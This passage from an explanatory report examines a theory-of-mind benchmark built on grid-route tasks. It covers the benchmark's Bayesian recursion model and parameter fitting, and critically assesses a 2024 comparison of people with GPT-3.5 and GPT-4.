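In the IIP task, Wang and colleagues put two restaurants, X and Y, and some walls on the grid. The actor knows where both restaurants are and prefers X. It has to make this preference clear early without walking far. It knows that the observer is cooperative and can understand an implicit message.

Drawing such a route requires some skill at navigating a grid, which GPT-4 didn't have. Wang and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to generate four routes for each problem, and the test-taker only has to choose one. The options appear in random order.

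| Route | What the actor does | Abilities the benchmark's designers say it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Takes the shortest way to X | Rationality |
| Avoidant | Stays away from Y, even if that makes the trip longer | Rationality, perspective switching, counterfactual reasoning |
| Reversed | Goes to Y first, then leaves it for X | Rationality, perspective switching, counterfactual reasoning |
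| Hybrid | Makes a small move away and back to rule out Y, adding as little distance as possible | All of these, plus cognitive flexibility |

Perspective switching means considering how things look to someone else, and counterfactual reasoning means thinking about what would have happened if the actor had chosen differently. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to adapt one's thinking when circumstances change.

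The multiple-choice format prevents a test-taker from failing just because it can't draw a legal path around a wall. But it also removes the most inventive part of the task, which is coming up with the signal. A random guesser would choose Hybrid a quarter of the time. The clearest route may not be among the options. In the example with restaurants in opposite corners, the 15 shortest routes to X differ greatly in legibility, and the option called Shortest can be only one of them.

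The 500 problems are of four types, depending on whether the Hybrid route crosses its own path and whether it passes close to Y. In Type I (106 problems), it does both. In Type II (135), it crosses its own path but stays away from Y. In Type III (125), it passes close to Y without crossing its own path. In Type IV (134), it does neither. The charts of results in the same paper give slightly different numbers for Types II, III and IV (131, 132 and 131), but the total for all four types is still 500.

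### When a detour pays

Whether Hybrid is the best option depends on the observer. Suppose there are no walls, the actor starts at (0,0), Y is straight ahead at (0,2), and X is beyond it at (0,4). The actor could walk straight past Y to X in four steps, which is the shortest route and a simple version of Reversed. Or it could step to the side, walk up the next column and step back in at X, which takes six steps and is a version of Avoidant.

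An observer who uses the extra-distance formula learns nothing from the first two steps straight ahead, because those steps are on the shortest routes to both restaurants. The third step takes the actor past Y. Going back would make the trip to Y two steps longer than necessary, so the probability of X rises to 0.88.

The sidestep makes the trip to either restaurant two steps longer, so the probability stays at 0.50. It is still 0.50 after three steps, when the actor is level with Y in the next column. It rises to 0.88 only with the fourth step, which takes the actor beyond Y, so the detour reveals the actor's goal later than the shorter route does.

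Now suppose the observer thinks that someone who wants X might step aside to signal it. As in the example of the woman in the square, the probability of a first sidestep is 0.2 for an actor who wants X and 0.02 for one who wants Y. A first sidestep then raises the probability that the actor wants X to 0.91, while a first step straight ahead lowers it slightly, to 0.45, so the detour is the better signal for this observer. This is reasoning at order 3. The task seems to encourage it by describing a cooperative observer who can understand an implicit message.

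With the first observer, an actor on an open grid never gains from a detour. A step changes this observer's belief only if it brings the actor nearer to one restaurant and takes it further from the other. The actor can always reach such steps towards X while staying on a shortest route to X, so some shortest route produces any level of confidence that a detour can, at least as soon.

Walls can change this. Suppose they fill the nine cells in the middle of the grid, so that the actor has to walk around the 16 cells at the edge. Going clockwise, it reaches Y after six steps and X after seven. Going anticlockwise, it reaches X after nine. If it goes clockwise, the observer's probability for X stays at 0.50 until the actor leaves Y and arrives at X. If it goes anticlockwise, the probability rises to 0.88 after two steps, because a trip to X will then take nine steps in total, two more than the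 shortest route, while a trip to Y will take ten, four more than the shortest route.

The actor can therefore be understood five steps sooner by walking two steps further. The instruction to be early, clear and economical does not specify whether the extra walking is worthwhile, so either route can satisfy it. An actor willing to walk one extra step to be understood two steps sooner should go anticlockwise, while an actor that would walk the extra step only to be understood three steps sooner should go clockwise.

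Loops are an even bigger problem for the first observer, which considers only the actor's current position. In Types I and II, which make up 241 of the 500 problems, the Hybrid routes return to a cell the actor has already visited. The observer's belief then reverts to exactly what it was on the first visit, losing anything it learned during the loop.

Most people would not forget so completely, and might well wonder why the actor had stepped away and come back. The model in *Showing versus Doing* evaluates the probability of each step separately, and predicts that when distance hardly matters, people will walk in loops to point out a goal. Wang and colleagues' own model gives extra weight to the moment when the actor leaves the other restaurant. The case for Hybrid depends on observers remembering and understanding such gestures.

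### An answer key or an audience

Wang and colleagues report how often people and models chose each route, but they do not calculate a percentage correct. They still treat a preference for Hybrid as evidence of reasoning at order 2 or above, so in practice Hybrid is the right answer. The main paper does not report showing the four routes to observers and asking what they concluded.

A fixed answer is easy to apply and holds every test-taker to the same standard, but it also builds in the designers' view of how observers think. A test-taker who expects the observer to use the extra-distance formula would have good reason to walk straight past Y. If the benchmark labelled that route Shortest, the test-taker would get no credit for perspective switching.

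The studies of animation, robots and demonstrations all let real observers judge the result, and researchers could do the same for the benchmark. They could reveal each route one step at a time and ask people, after every step, how likely it is that the actor prefers X. Averaging the answers, with more weight on the early ones, would give a legibility score for the route. The observers should know that the actor is trying to communicate, because the task assumes it. With four routes for each of 500 problems, people would have to rate 2,000 routes, but researchers would have to collect the ratings only once.

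The researchers would still have to decide how much extra distance a clearer signal is worth. They could state the penalty for distance in the instructions, for example by deducting a fixed number of points for each extra step. The best route would then depend on the map, the penalty and what observers actually understand. If observers disagreed about a route, its scores would reflect that, and the researchers could leave out problems in which two routes scored about equally well.

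An actor can choose a route that observers understand without thinking about them. *Showing versus Doing* addresses this by comparing people who have an audience with people who don't. The IIP task could include the same comparison by showing test-takers each map with and without an observer. If they chose the more informative route only when someone was watching, the observer must have affected their choice.

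The problems should include some maps where the shortest route also shows the goal most clearly, to catch test-takers who take a detour whenever the instructions mention an observer.

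## The mathematical model used as the standard of comparison

Whether a detour is a good signal depends on what the observer concludes from it. In the examples so far, those conclusions came from likelihoods picked for illustration, but a benchmark needs a more systematic source. An ideal observer is a model that calculates how probable each hypothesis is, given a route and stated assumptions, and an ideal actor is a model that calculates which routes work best on that observer.

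A designer needs an ideal observer to tell caution from error. When the actor in the IR task takes the last truck, Y, a test-taker who is only 80% sure that Y is the favourite has judged the evidence perfectly, but the designer has to calculate the right answer to know that. An ideal actor helps with a different ambiguity. A test-taker who picks the shortest route in the IIP task may not have thought about the observer, or may have decided that a clearer signal wasn't worth the extra steps. A model with separate numbers for the effort of walking and the strength of a signal can at least represent the difference.

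Such a standard is ideal only for the possibilities it includes, as in Baker and colleagues' example of the woman who turns and runs the other way. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) treats this as a general weakness of inverse-planning models. It addresses the problem by using a language model to propose hypotheses and actions, and a Bayesian calculation to weigh the hypotheses.

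### A table and two alternating updates

Wang and colleagues use one algorithm for both tasks. It starts from a table, M, with a row for every route γ and a column for every hypothesis h, such as "the actor prefers X". Each entry measures how strongly the route goes with the hypothesis. The algorithm also needs a prior over hypotheses, P(h), and a prior over routes, P(γ). It then runs as follows:

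1. Scale each column of M so that it adds up to 1. The result is P₀(γ | h), the probability of each route under each hypothesis at order 0.
2. Update the observer by Bayes' rule: P₁(h | γ) ∝ P₀(γ | h) × P(h).
3. Update the actor: P₂(γ | h) ∝ P₁(h | γ) × P(γ). The actor now favours routes that would lead the observer to h.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new tables to get orders 3, 4, 5 and so on.

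An IR answer therefore comes from an odd order and an IIP answer from an even one.

The published algorithm uses equals signs, with P(γ) and P(h) as denominators. If the equations were read literally, step 3 would undo step 2 and return the actor to order 0. The denominators have to be new totals, recalculated on every turn so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* by Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), one of the two papers from which Wang and colleagues took the recursion, uses them this way.

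Suppose an actor can take a straight route or a bent one. An actor who wants X takes the bent route with probability 0.20, and one who wants Y takes it with probability 0.05. Before seeing the route, the observer considers X and Y equally likely. If the observer sees the bent route, the probability of X is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 0.80. If the observer sees the straight route, the probability of X is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95), or 0.457.

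At order 2, an actor who wants X compares those two beliefs and takes the bent route with probability 0.80/(0.80 + 0.457), or 0.64. Thinking about the observer more than triples this actor's use of the bent route. An actor who wants Y compares 0.20 with 0.543 and takes the bent route with probability 0.27.

| Order | Whose table | Bent route | Straight route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Actor | 0.20 if X, 0.05 if Y | 0.80 if X, 0.95 if Y |
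| 1 | Observer | Belief in X: 0.80 | Belief in X: 0.46 |
| 2 | Actor | 0.64 if X, 0.27 if Y | 0.36 if X, 0.73 if Y |
| 3 | Observer | Belief in X: 0.70 | Belief in X: 0.33 |
| 4 | Actor | 0.68 if X, 0.31 if Y | 0.32 if X, 0.69 if Y |
| 5 | Observer | Belief in X: 0.69 | Belief in X: 0.32 |

After that the numbers hardly change. The observer's belief in X settles at about 0.69 after a bent route and 0.31 after a straight one.

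### Why more recursion does not always sharpen the signal

The bent route is better evidence of the actor's goal to an observer at order 1 than to one at order 3, even though the order-3 observer understands that the actor is signalling. This is because the order-2 actor chooses routes in proportion to the observer's beliefs instead of always choosing the best one. An actor who wants Y ought never to take the bent route, but sometimes does because the observer would still give Y a probability of 0.20 after seeing it. The bent route is common by order 2, although it was rare and strong evidence of the goal at order 0.

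The straight route, meanwhile, has become better evidence for Y, whose probability rises from 0.54 to 0.69. Yang and colleagues measure communication by the average probability that the observer assigns to the true hypothesis. In this example, the average rises from 0.53 for an order-0 actor and an order-1 observer to 0.57 in the long run, so communication improves slightly even though the most striking signal gets weaker.

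The figure of 0.69 follows from the starting table. Multiply the two entries that fit (bent for X, straight for Y) and divide by the product of the other two:

(0.20 × 0.95)/(0.80 × 0.05) = 4.75

Each update multiplies whole rows or columns by a constant, and the constants cancel out of this ratio, so it stays at 4.75. With uniform priors the table ends up symmetrical, with probability p for both fitting entries and 1 − p for the others. Then (p/(1 − p))² = 4.75, which gives p = 0.69. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, prove that two square starting tables lead to the same end point exactly when they share all such ratios. They also prove that the recursion converges for tables that aren't square, which matters for the IIP task because its table has four routes and two restaurants.

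A zero in the table changes the outcome. If an actor who wants Y never takes the bent route, an observer who sees that route is certain the actor wants X. The belief in Y after a straight route then climbs from 0.56 to 0.76 to 0.84 and on towards 1, because an actor who wants X becomes increasingly likely to take the bent one. Yang and colleagues prove that a square table leads to perfect communication exactly when there is only one way to pair every hypothesis with a possible signal of its own.

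Number words have this structure. "Two of the apples are red" is literally true when three are red, but people take it to mean exactly two. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the other source of the recursion, the full calculation also gives "exactly two" and communication is perfect, but stopping after one step gives a score of only 0.5.

The result also depends on how decisive the actor is. The model in *Showing versus Doing* raises the observer's belief to a power, λ, before the actor chooses a route. The algorithm above uses λ = 1. With λ = 2, an order-2 actor who wants X takes the bent route with probability 0.75, and one who wants Y takes it with probability 0.12. The order-3 observer's belief in X then rises to 0.86, whereas it falls to 0.70 with λ = 1 and to 0.60 with λ = 0.5. Each further round squares the ratio of 4.75 when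 λ = 2, which leads to certainty, and takes its square root when λ = 0.5, until the route carries no information.

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, prove that λ = 1 is the dividing line for a broader class of tables, in which hypotheses are equally likely, no signal carries a penalty and there are as many signals as hypotheses. They also show that deeper recursion maximises a trade-off between successful communication and the effort of choosing signals precisely, so communication can become less successful as recursion deepens. Other researchers had conjectured that it always becomes more successful.

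Their paper is about rational speech act models, which apply the same recursion to language. A speaker takes the place of the actor and a listener the place of the observer. The recursion usually starts with a listener who takes words literally. For example, a speaker might have to use a single word to identify one of three faces: one with a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with glasses and a hat. If the speaker says "glasses", a literal listener can't tell which of the two faces with glasses is meant. A listener who thinks about the speaker will choose the face with glasses and a moustache, because the speaker could have said "hat" to identify the other one, whereas "moustache" would have been ambiguous.

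Many models of teaching, language and robots are the same calculation stopped at different points. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* lists rational speech act models as stopping after one or two steps, and the theory of Yang and colleagues as continuing until the result stops changing. Continuing adds clarity and also helps when the two parties start with slightly different tables. In simulations, these differences harmed communication less when the parties ran the recursion to the end than when they stopped after one step. The harm was greater for more decisive actors, because a high λ magnifies small disagreements about what a signal means.

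### Four numbers that describe an actor

The recursion can't start without a table and priors. Wang and colleagues treat all hypotheses as equally likely and make long routes less likely:

P(γ) ∝ e^(−α × length of γ)

They fill in the table by adding up evidence along the route:

M(γ, h) ∝ Σ φ(γ up to step k, h) × e^(−βk), summed over the steps k

The function φ measures how strongly the route so far points to h. In the IIP task it has two parts. The first part uses a colouring procedure that gives each cell a level for each restaurant, and a step into a cell at level ℓ contributes e^(−θℓ). The second part adds δ if the actor has just left the other restaurant.

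| Parameter | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | The cost of length | If e^(−α) = 0.7, each extra step multiplies a route's prior by 0.7 |
| β | Urgency | If e^(−β) = 0.5, evidence counts half as much with every step that passes |
| θ | How evidence builds up near a target | If e^(−θ) = 0.99, a difference of one level hardly matters; if it is 0.3, it matters a lot |
| δ | The pulse from visibly leaving the other restaurant | If δ = 100, the pulse is about a hundred times as strong as an ordinary step |

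The parameters interact. Suppose that δ = 100, e^(−θ) = 0.99, and the actor leaves Y for X on the fifth step. If e^(−β) = 0.5, the pulse still adds 100 × 0.5⁵, or about 3.1, compared with about 0.5 for the first step of any route, so going to Y first and then rejecting it is a powerful signal. If e^(−β) = 0.2, the pulse comes too late to matter, adding only about 0.03, compared with about 0.2 for a first step.

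In the published formula, the pulse occurs only if the actor's previous cell was the other restaurant. A Hybrid route that steps away and back without entering Y gets no pulse, so only the model's other three numbers can account for the appeal of that movement.

For the IR task, where walking carries no penalty (α = 0), Wang and colleagues set β to minus infinity, which puts all the weight on the end of the route, because the observer has seen the whole route. φ has two rules. If the actor stops at a truck without having passed over all four, every order with that truck first gets a 1. If the actor has seen all four trucks, every order with the absent truck first and the chosen truck second gets a 1. Only the first rule applies when the actor stops early, which leaves 24 orders. Both rules apply when the actor takes the last truck, which leaves 30, and only the second applies when the actor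 goes back, which leaves six.

These sets match the answer key, but the match isn't independent confirmation, because φ is the answer key's reasoning written as a formula. φ doesn't calculate what a sensible actor would do.

Research on observer-aware planning instead derives the table from a plan. Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, start from a standard model of step-by-step decisions and let the actor's reward depend on what the observer believes. The program usually predicts those beliefs with the observer model from the 2009 maze studies. In one maze, an actor would go south with probability 0.08 if it wanted goal A and 0.05 if it wanted goal B. Stepping south therefore raises an undecided observer's belief in A to 0.62, so an actor that wants A takes this detour.

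The method also applies to tasks other than choosing routes. In one example, a robot has to stack lettered blocks to spell ARMS, and the observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. The efficient first move is to take the S off the pile, which is equally useful for either word. The legible plan starts by putting R on top of A, which makes RAMS harder to spell.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem in this general form is PSPACE-complete, so no known method for solving it stays fast as the problem grows. The IIP task avoids the search by providing four ready-made routes.

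Observer-aware planning can also model observers who know less than the actor. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* by Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), the observer may see only part of the scene, so an actor might choose a path partly because it is in view. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* adds that the observer may be wrong about what the robot can do. The plan must then be legible to someone with that mistaken belief, which is why Persiani and Hellström argue that legible planning requires reasoning at order 2. In the benchmark's model, by contrast, actor and observer share one table and both know the whole map.

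### Fitting the model, and what a good fit leaves open

In the IIP task, Wang and colleagues use the model to describe the choices that people and LLMs make, not to mark them. They fit it by maximum likelihood. For any setting of the four numbers, the model gives each route in each problem a probability. The fitting program multiplies the probabilities of the routes that someone chose and looks for the setting that makes the product largest. Suppose a person chooses Hybrid, Hybrid and Shortest in three problems. A setting that gave those choices probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 would have a product of 0.06. One that gave them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 would fit better, with a product of 0.08.

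Wang and colleagues fitted the model to each LLM, to the average of the human answers and to individual people. Each person had chosen only six routes, which is little data for estimating four parameters. The estimates for people differed considerably from those for GPT-4, released in 2023.

To check that the model was reasonable, Wang and colleagues tried it at order 2 on one example map. With δ = 100 and e^(−θ) = 0.99, they could make any of the four routes the most probable by changing only α and β. They count this as a strength because a model of people should be able to represent how people differ. But it also means that an actor at order 2 can prefer Shortest, the route that Wang and colleagues associate with order 0. A good fit can indicate how much someone seems to mind walking if we assume they reason at order 2, but it can't confirm that assumption.

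Suppose the bent route is two steps longer than the straight one and each step multiplies a route's prior by 0.38, so that the detour multiplies it by about 1/7. At order 2, an actor who wants X now takes the bent route with probability 0.20, and one who wants Y takes it with probability 0.05. These are exactly the probabilities at order 0, so someone who saw only the routes could not tell, even after a thousand trips, whether the actor was ignoring the observer or was thinking about the observer and strongly disliked walking.

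More maps would help, because a model that has to fit choices on hundreds of maps with the same four numbers is much less flexible than it looks on one. For example, if the bent route on another map were only one step longer and the starting table were the same, the order-2 actor who wants X would take it 40% of the time, and the order-0 actor would still take it 20% of the time. A useful test would be to fit an order-0 model and an order-2 model to some of the maps and see which better predicts the choices on the rest. The main paper reports no such comparison between orders.

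Real data can also leave the depth uncertain. Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted two models to people's answers in a game like the one with the three faces. Their standard speech act model did best at a depth of 1 (correlation 0.98), while a slight variant, in which speakers also favour signals that are common overall, did best at a depth of 5 (correlation 0.97).

Economists have the same difficulty with level-k models, in which a level-0 player doesn't think about the others and players at each higher level expect their opponents to be one level below. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which players claim bundles from a fixed stock of goods. A level-1 player claims whatever a level-0 player would leave. A level-2 player claims whatever the level-1 player would leave, which is the level-0 player's bundle again. No analysis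 can separate levels 0 and 2 in that game, so the designer has to choose a different one.

Careless answers also make it harder to estimate how people reason. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) estimated the share of level-0 players in one collection of experiments at 18% with one model and 32% with another. The first model could not distinguish a level-0 player choosing at random from a more sophisticated player making random mistakes.

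*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) points out that a question about what one person thinks another believes may be solvable by a shortcut, so the wording of a question doesn't show how deep the reasoning must go. The paper proposes to measure depth by counting the separate events on which the chain of beliefs depends.

A more direct approach is to ask participants about their beliefs. In the experiment in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), participants chose a strategy and also stated what they expected others to do. One participant chose a strategy called AD, which would have suited a level-1 or a level-2 player equally well, so only her stated beliefs identified her as level 2. Another participant also chose AD, which alone would have made her look like a level-k reasoner, but her stated beliefs were far from those of either level. An IIP test could likewise ask the test-taker,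 at each step of the chosen route, how likely the observer now thinks it is that the actor prefers X.

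## The 2024 experiment: people against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Wang and colleagues gave both tasks to people and to three OpenAI models from 2023. They concluded that the models reasoned only at order 0, while people reasoned at order 2 or above. People did better than the models on most measures, but the benchmark can't provide enough evidence for the conclusion about orders. The models tested are also far behind the best ones of December 2026, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

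### The procedure

The 75 participants did both tasks online, in random order. Forty-four worked from text alone, and 31 also had pictures of the grids. In the IR task, each person answered two problems of each type, read a solved example in which the actor goes back to an earlier truck, and then answered two more problems. In the IIP task, they answered one problem of each of the four types, read an example of Type III, and then answered two more.

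GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4 worked from the text version. Each model answered the whole set of problems zero-shot, with no solved example, and then again one-shot, with one example in the prompt. Each problem started a new conversation, so a model could not build on its earlier answers. The researchers had far more data on the models than on people. Before seeing the example, the 44 people in the text group gave 264 IR answers and 176 IIP answers in total.

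The text version of an IR problem shows the grid as rows of letters and the route as a list of coordinates. Notes beside the coordinates list which trucks the actor can see from each position and which it remembers, so test-takers don't have to work out what the walls hide. The last line gives the truck the actor picks. Test-takers still have to notice that the grid contains four trucks while the question covers five foods.

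### Inferring preferences

The table gives each group's score under the Strict rule and the higher of its scores under the two looser rules, Favorite and Visible.

| | Strict, no example | Strict, after example | Higher looser score, no example | Higher looser score, after example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
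| People (text) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| People (pictures) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Before the example, GPT-4 scored less than half as well as people under the Strict rule, and people themselves got more than half of the answers wrong. It was close behind them under the two looser rules. After the example, GPT-4 scored 0.91 under one looser rule, which was higher than people's score, but only 0.46 under the other.

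The Strict scores for each type of problem show where the difference lay.

| | Actor stops early | Actor takes the last truck | Actor goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no example | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| People (text), no example | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| People (pictures), no example | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4, after example | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| People (text), after example | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
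| People (pictures), after example | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.94 |

The clearest difference in the experiment was on problems where the actor went back to an earlier truck. More than half of people's answers were right without help, while GPT-4 failed on all 118 problems.

One example raised GPT-4's score on these problems to 92%. The example gave the answer, with the absent truck first, and explained the reasoning. But GPT-4 did worse than before on the other two types, and it got none of the last-truck problems right. This could be because GPT-4 copied the form of the example's answer and put the absent truck first where it didn't belong. Such an answer would still pass under the Visible rule, but on an early stop it would fail under Favorite and Strict.

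The researchers also gave the models more examples. When they added an example of an early stop, GPT-4's score on early stops rose from about 0.3 to 0.7. When they added a last-truck problem, its score on those rose from zero to about 0.5. But its score on problems where the actor goes back fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3. GPT-4 could learn each kind of answer from an example, but it had trouble telling which kind a new problem required.

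People improved on all three types after seeing a single example. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that people generalise from what they learn, but the statistical support is thin. In the text group, people improved significantly only on the type the example had shown (p = 0.015, the probability of a difference at least this large if the example had no effect). In the picture group, they also improved significantly on early stops (p = 0.04). GPT-4 differed more clearly from people in how much worse it became on the types it hadn't been shown.

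Both groups of people did worst when the actor took the last truck. Some may have been marked wrong because they gave the absent truck a definite position. If so, their low scores reflect how people report uncertainty more than whether they can infer a preference from a route.

### Choosing a route

In the IIP task, people most often chose Hybrid, the route with a small move to rule out the other restaurant. The GPT-4 models strongly favoured Shortest. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo did not understand either task.

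In a small side test, the researchers gave 20 problems from each task to GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and compared its answers with those of people who saw pictures.

| Route chosen | GPT-4V | People (pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 50% | 20% |
| Reversed | 35% | 15% |
| Avoidant | 10% | 15% |
| Hybrid | 5% | 50% |

There were so few problems that a single choice by GPT-4V changes the result by five percentage points, but the difference in Hybrid choices is too large for one or two choices to explain. The pictures didn't help GPT-4V much with inferring preferences either. It scored 0.20 under the Strict rule, about the same as GPT-4 on the full set of text problems, while people scored 0.60.

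Wang and colleagues fitted their Bayesian model to the choices to estimate sensitivity to distance and delay. Most people's estimates fell in the range where the model makes Hybrid the most probable route. GPT-4's estimates fell where the model favours a mixture of Shortest and Reversed, the route where the actor walks to the other restaurant first.

A solved example made almost no difference to the models' routes. Wang and colleagues report that people chose Shortest noticeably less often after the example, but they found no reliable change in the full distribution of choices in either the text group (p = 0.42) or the picture group (p = 0.99).

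The example may be the reason, because it describes the four routes and what each would convey to the observer but does not identify the best one. Its Hybrid and Shortest routes also both take six steps, so it does not show how much extra walking a clear signal is worth.

People's choices depended heavily on the map. The mix of routes differed between the four types of problem in both groups (p < 0.001), so people's preference for Hybrid was not a fixed habit.

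### What a small model learned from the patterns

Wang and colleagues suspected that a model could do well on their benchmark by recognising patterns. To test this, they trained T5, a small, older language model, on versions of the problems with most of the social description removed. The stripped IR problems kept only the string of grid symbols, the coordinates, and the notes on what the actor saw, remembered and picked.

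After training on all three types, T5 got 96.6% of new IR problems right under the Strict rule. This high score is not very surprising, because the notes contain nearly everything a solver needs. To identify the type of problem, a program only has to check whether the actor remembers all four trucks when it picks one, and whether it picks the one it saw last. Each type has its own form of answer.

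T5 did not generalize from one type of problem to another. When the researchers left a type out of the training, the model's accuracy on that type was zero. For example, a model trained only on early stops got every early stop right and every other problem wrong. Its training data included no answers that put the absent truck first, and it did not infer that such an answer was needed.

For the IIP task, the researchers trained T5 to name a route's type from the route alone, without the map. It was right 94.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Hybrid routes have a recognisable shape, so a test-taker who had learned that Hybrid earns the credit could usually pick it out without looking at where the restaurants were.

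In a harder version, T5 received the map and all four routes and had to name the type of each. Leaving Type I out of the training reduced accuracy on Type I only from 98% to 94%, but leaving out Type IV reduced accuracy on Type IV from 79% to 36%. When both Type III and Type IV were left out, accuracy on Type IV was under 5%.

These tests show that a model can score high without reasoning about minds, at least after training on similar problems, but they don't show whether GPT-4 took such a shortcut. In the IIP task, it evidently didn't use T5's shortcut, which would have led it to Hybrid. The IR task gives better evidence that it took some shortcut, because GPT-4 became very good at the type in its example but no better at the others, much as T5 did after training on one type.

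### Did people have an unfair advantage?

People had already worked through six problems covering all three types before they saw the solved IR example, while the models had been given none. The "after example" scores therefore compare people who knew the task with models given it for the first time.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, explain how differences like this can produce a false gap between people and models. In one study of sentences with nested clauses, people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a poor score is evidence of a missing ability only if the test conditions were fair.

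The six problems probably did not help people much here. Among the answers people gave before seeing the example, the researchers found no significant difference between earlier and later ones in either group (p = 0.56 for text and 0.68 for pictures). The published procedure does not mention any feedback, so people could become familiar with the format but could not find out whether they were right. Practice is an especially weak explanation for the scores without an example, where GPT-4 trailed people by 0.21 to 0.48, because people had done only a few problems by then.

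The test with several examples is more favourable to the objection. With three examples, one of each type, GPT-4's overall Strict score was about 0.6, roughly the same as the text group's after one example. But those examples gave GPT-4 an explained answer for every type in the test, which is more help than people had. The examples closed most of the gap in the average score, but GPT-4 still didn't perform much like a person. When the actor went back, it scored about 0.3, against people's 0.9.

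### The claim about orders

Wang and colleagues base their claim about orders mainly on the models' preference for Shortest and people's preference for Hybrid in the IIP task.

"Only order 0" is hard to sustain under the paper's own framework, which classes the IR task as order 1, because GPT-4 solved 40% of the early stops without an example. GPT-4 may have used an easy shortcut, "the truck where it stopped is the favourite", but people could have used it too. Evidence that people did more than this has to come from the problems where the shortcut fails. On those problems, people did far better than GPT-4 before the example and about equally well after it.

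GPT-4 often chose the Reversed route, which also casts some doubt on the claim. The benchmark's scheme labels that route as involving perspective switching and counterfactual reasoning. If the labels are right, GPT-4 often did more than plan the quickest route to the food.

The labels themselves are doubtful, though, as one published problem shows. The actor starts near the top of the grid. Restaurant Y is two steps straight down, and X is two rows below Y and one column to the left. Because of the walls, every five-step route to X goes through Y. Two of the four options take five steps, and they differ only in that, after Y, one turns left a row sooner than the other. One of them must be Shortest and the other Reversed, because no other option fits either description.

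On this map, a test-taker who wasn't thinking about the observer might pick either shorter route, and the benchmark would associate one choice with order 0 and treat the other as evidence of perspective switching. Hybrid takes seven steps and passes Y in the next column. As with the earlier detour around Y, an observer using the extra-distance formula would recognise the goal one step later from Hybrid than from either shorter route, so an actor who had thought carefully about such an observer would reject Hybrid. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 500 problems have this structure.

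The task's wording gives their interpretation some support. Test-takers read that the actor's primary goal was to signal its preference as early and unambiguously as possible, and that getting to the restaurant quickly was secondary, whereas the short description in the paper asks for an early, clear signal and a short route without ranking them. On maps where a detour would reveal the preference sooner, a test-taker who chooses Shortest has failed to follow the instructions. GPT-4 chose Shortest so often that it must have failed in this way on some of these maps, but misjudging the routes could also cause that failure.

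The fitted model can't settle the question, because the researchers used its order-2 predictions to interpret the fits. They in effect described GPT-4 as an actor who considers the observer, which conflicts with the statement that it never got beyond order 0.

The evidence that people reason at order 2 or above is also indirect. In the side test, half of people's choices were routes other than Hybrid, and no individual made more than six choices in the whole IIP task. A typical person may well have thought about the observer, since people were instructed to and many chose Hybrid, the route designed for that purpose. But some could have chosen it because they liked a compromise between the direct route and the long one.

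Other tests from the same period found that GPT-4 could reason beyond order 0. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote seven short stories about social situations and asked GPT-4 and people whether statements about them were true or false. The statements ranged from what one character thought about another to much deeper nestings. Street and colleagues count the first person's own mental state as order 1, so their order 3 corresponds to order 2 here. At that depth, GPT-4 judged 95% of the statements correctly and people 93%. Across all depths, their performance did not differ significantly.

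That study based its human score on the majority answer to each statement, from a pool of more than 29,000 responses, so the score doesn't show individual mistakes. True-or-false questions are also easier to answer with a shortcut than questions that require a plan. In 2024, Street and colleagues suggested that the best models had developed a general capacity for theory of mind. In the abstract of the journal version, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026), they suggest more cautiously that the linguistic abilities of large models may support more complex inferences about minds.

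*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a 2023 study, closer to the IR task, in which GPT-4's inferences followed human patterns on problems about how people's perceptions, beliefs and actions are connected. GPT-4 could evidently answer correctly about other minds in some settings but not in others, which a single number for the order of its reasoning doesn't capture.

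The results support narrower conclusions than the headline claim. GPT-4 needed to see an example before it inferred the favourite of an actor that went back, whereas people often inferred it without one. GPT-4 also used the example less flexibly than people did, and it seldom chose the routes that people preferred for signalling. These findings describe how a 2023 model behaved on small grids, and they don't depend on any claim about the depth of its reasoning.

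### No rerun on later models

No one appears to have published results for later models on these IR and IIP problems, so the existing results don't establish whether people and the leading models still differ, by how much, or in which direction. Results from other tests suggest that the old scores are a poor guide to current models. On a 2026 test in which the test-taker must act to change what others believe, GPT-5, released in 2025, did better than the human participants, according to Prolific, a research-recruitment company that collaborated on the study.

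A rerun would be fairly easy, since Wang and colleagues released their code and data. Because of that release, the problems and their answers may be in the training data of models developed since 2024. Researchers could avoid this by using the generation algorithms to make new maps. They could also make the conditions equal for models and people by giving the models, in one conversation, the same series of problems that people worked through in one sitting.

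## Later tests of inferring preferences and beliefs from actions

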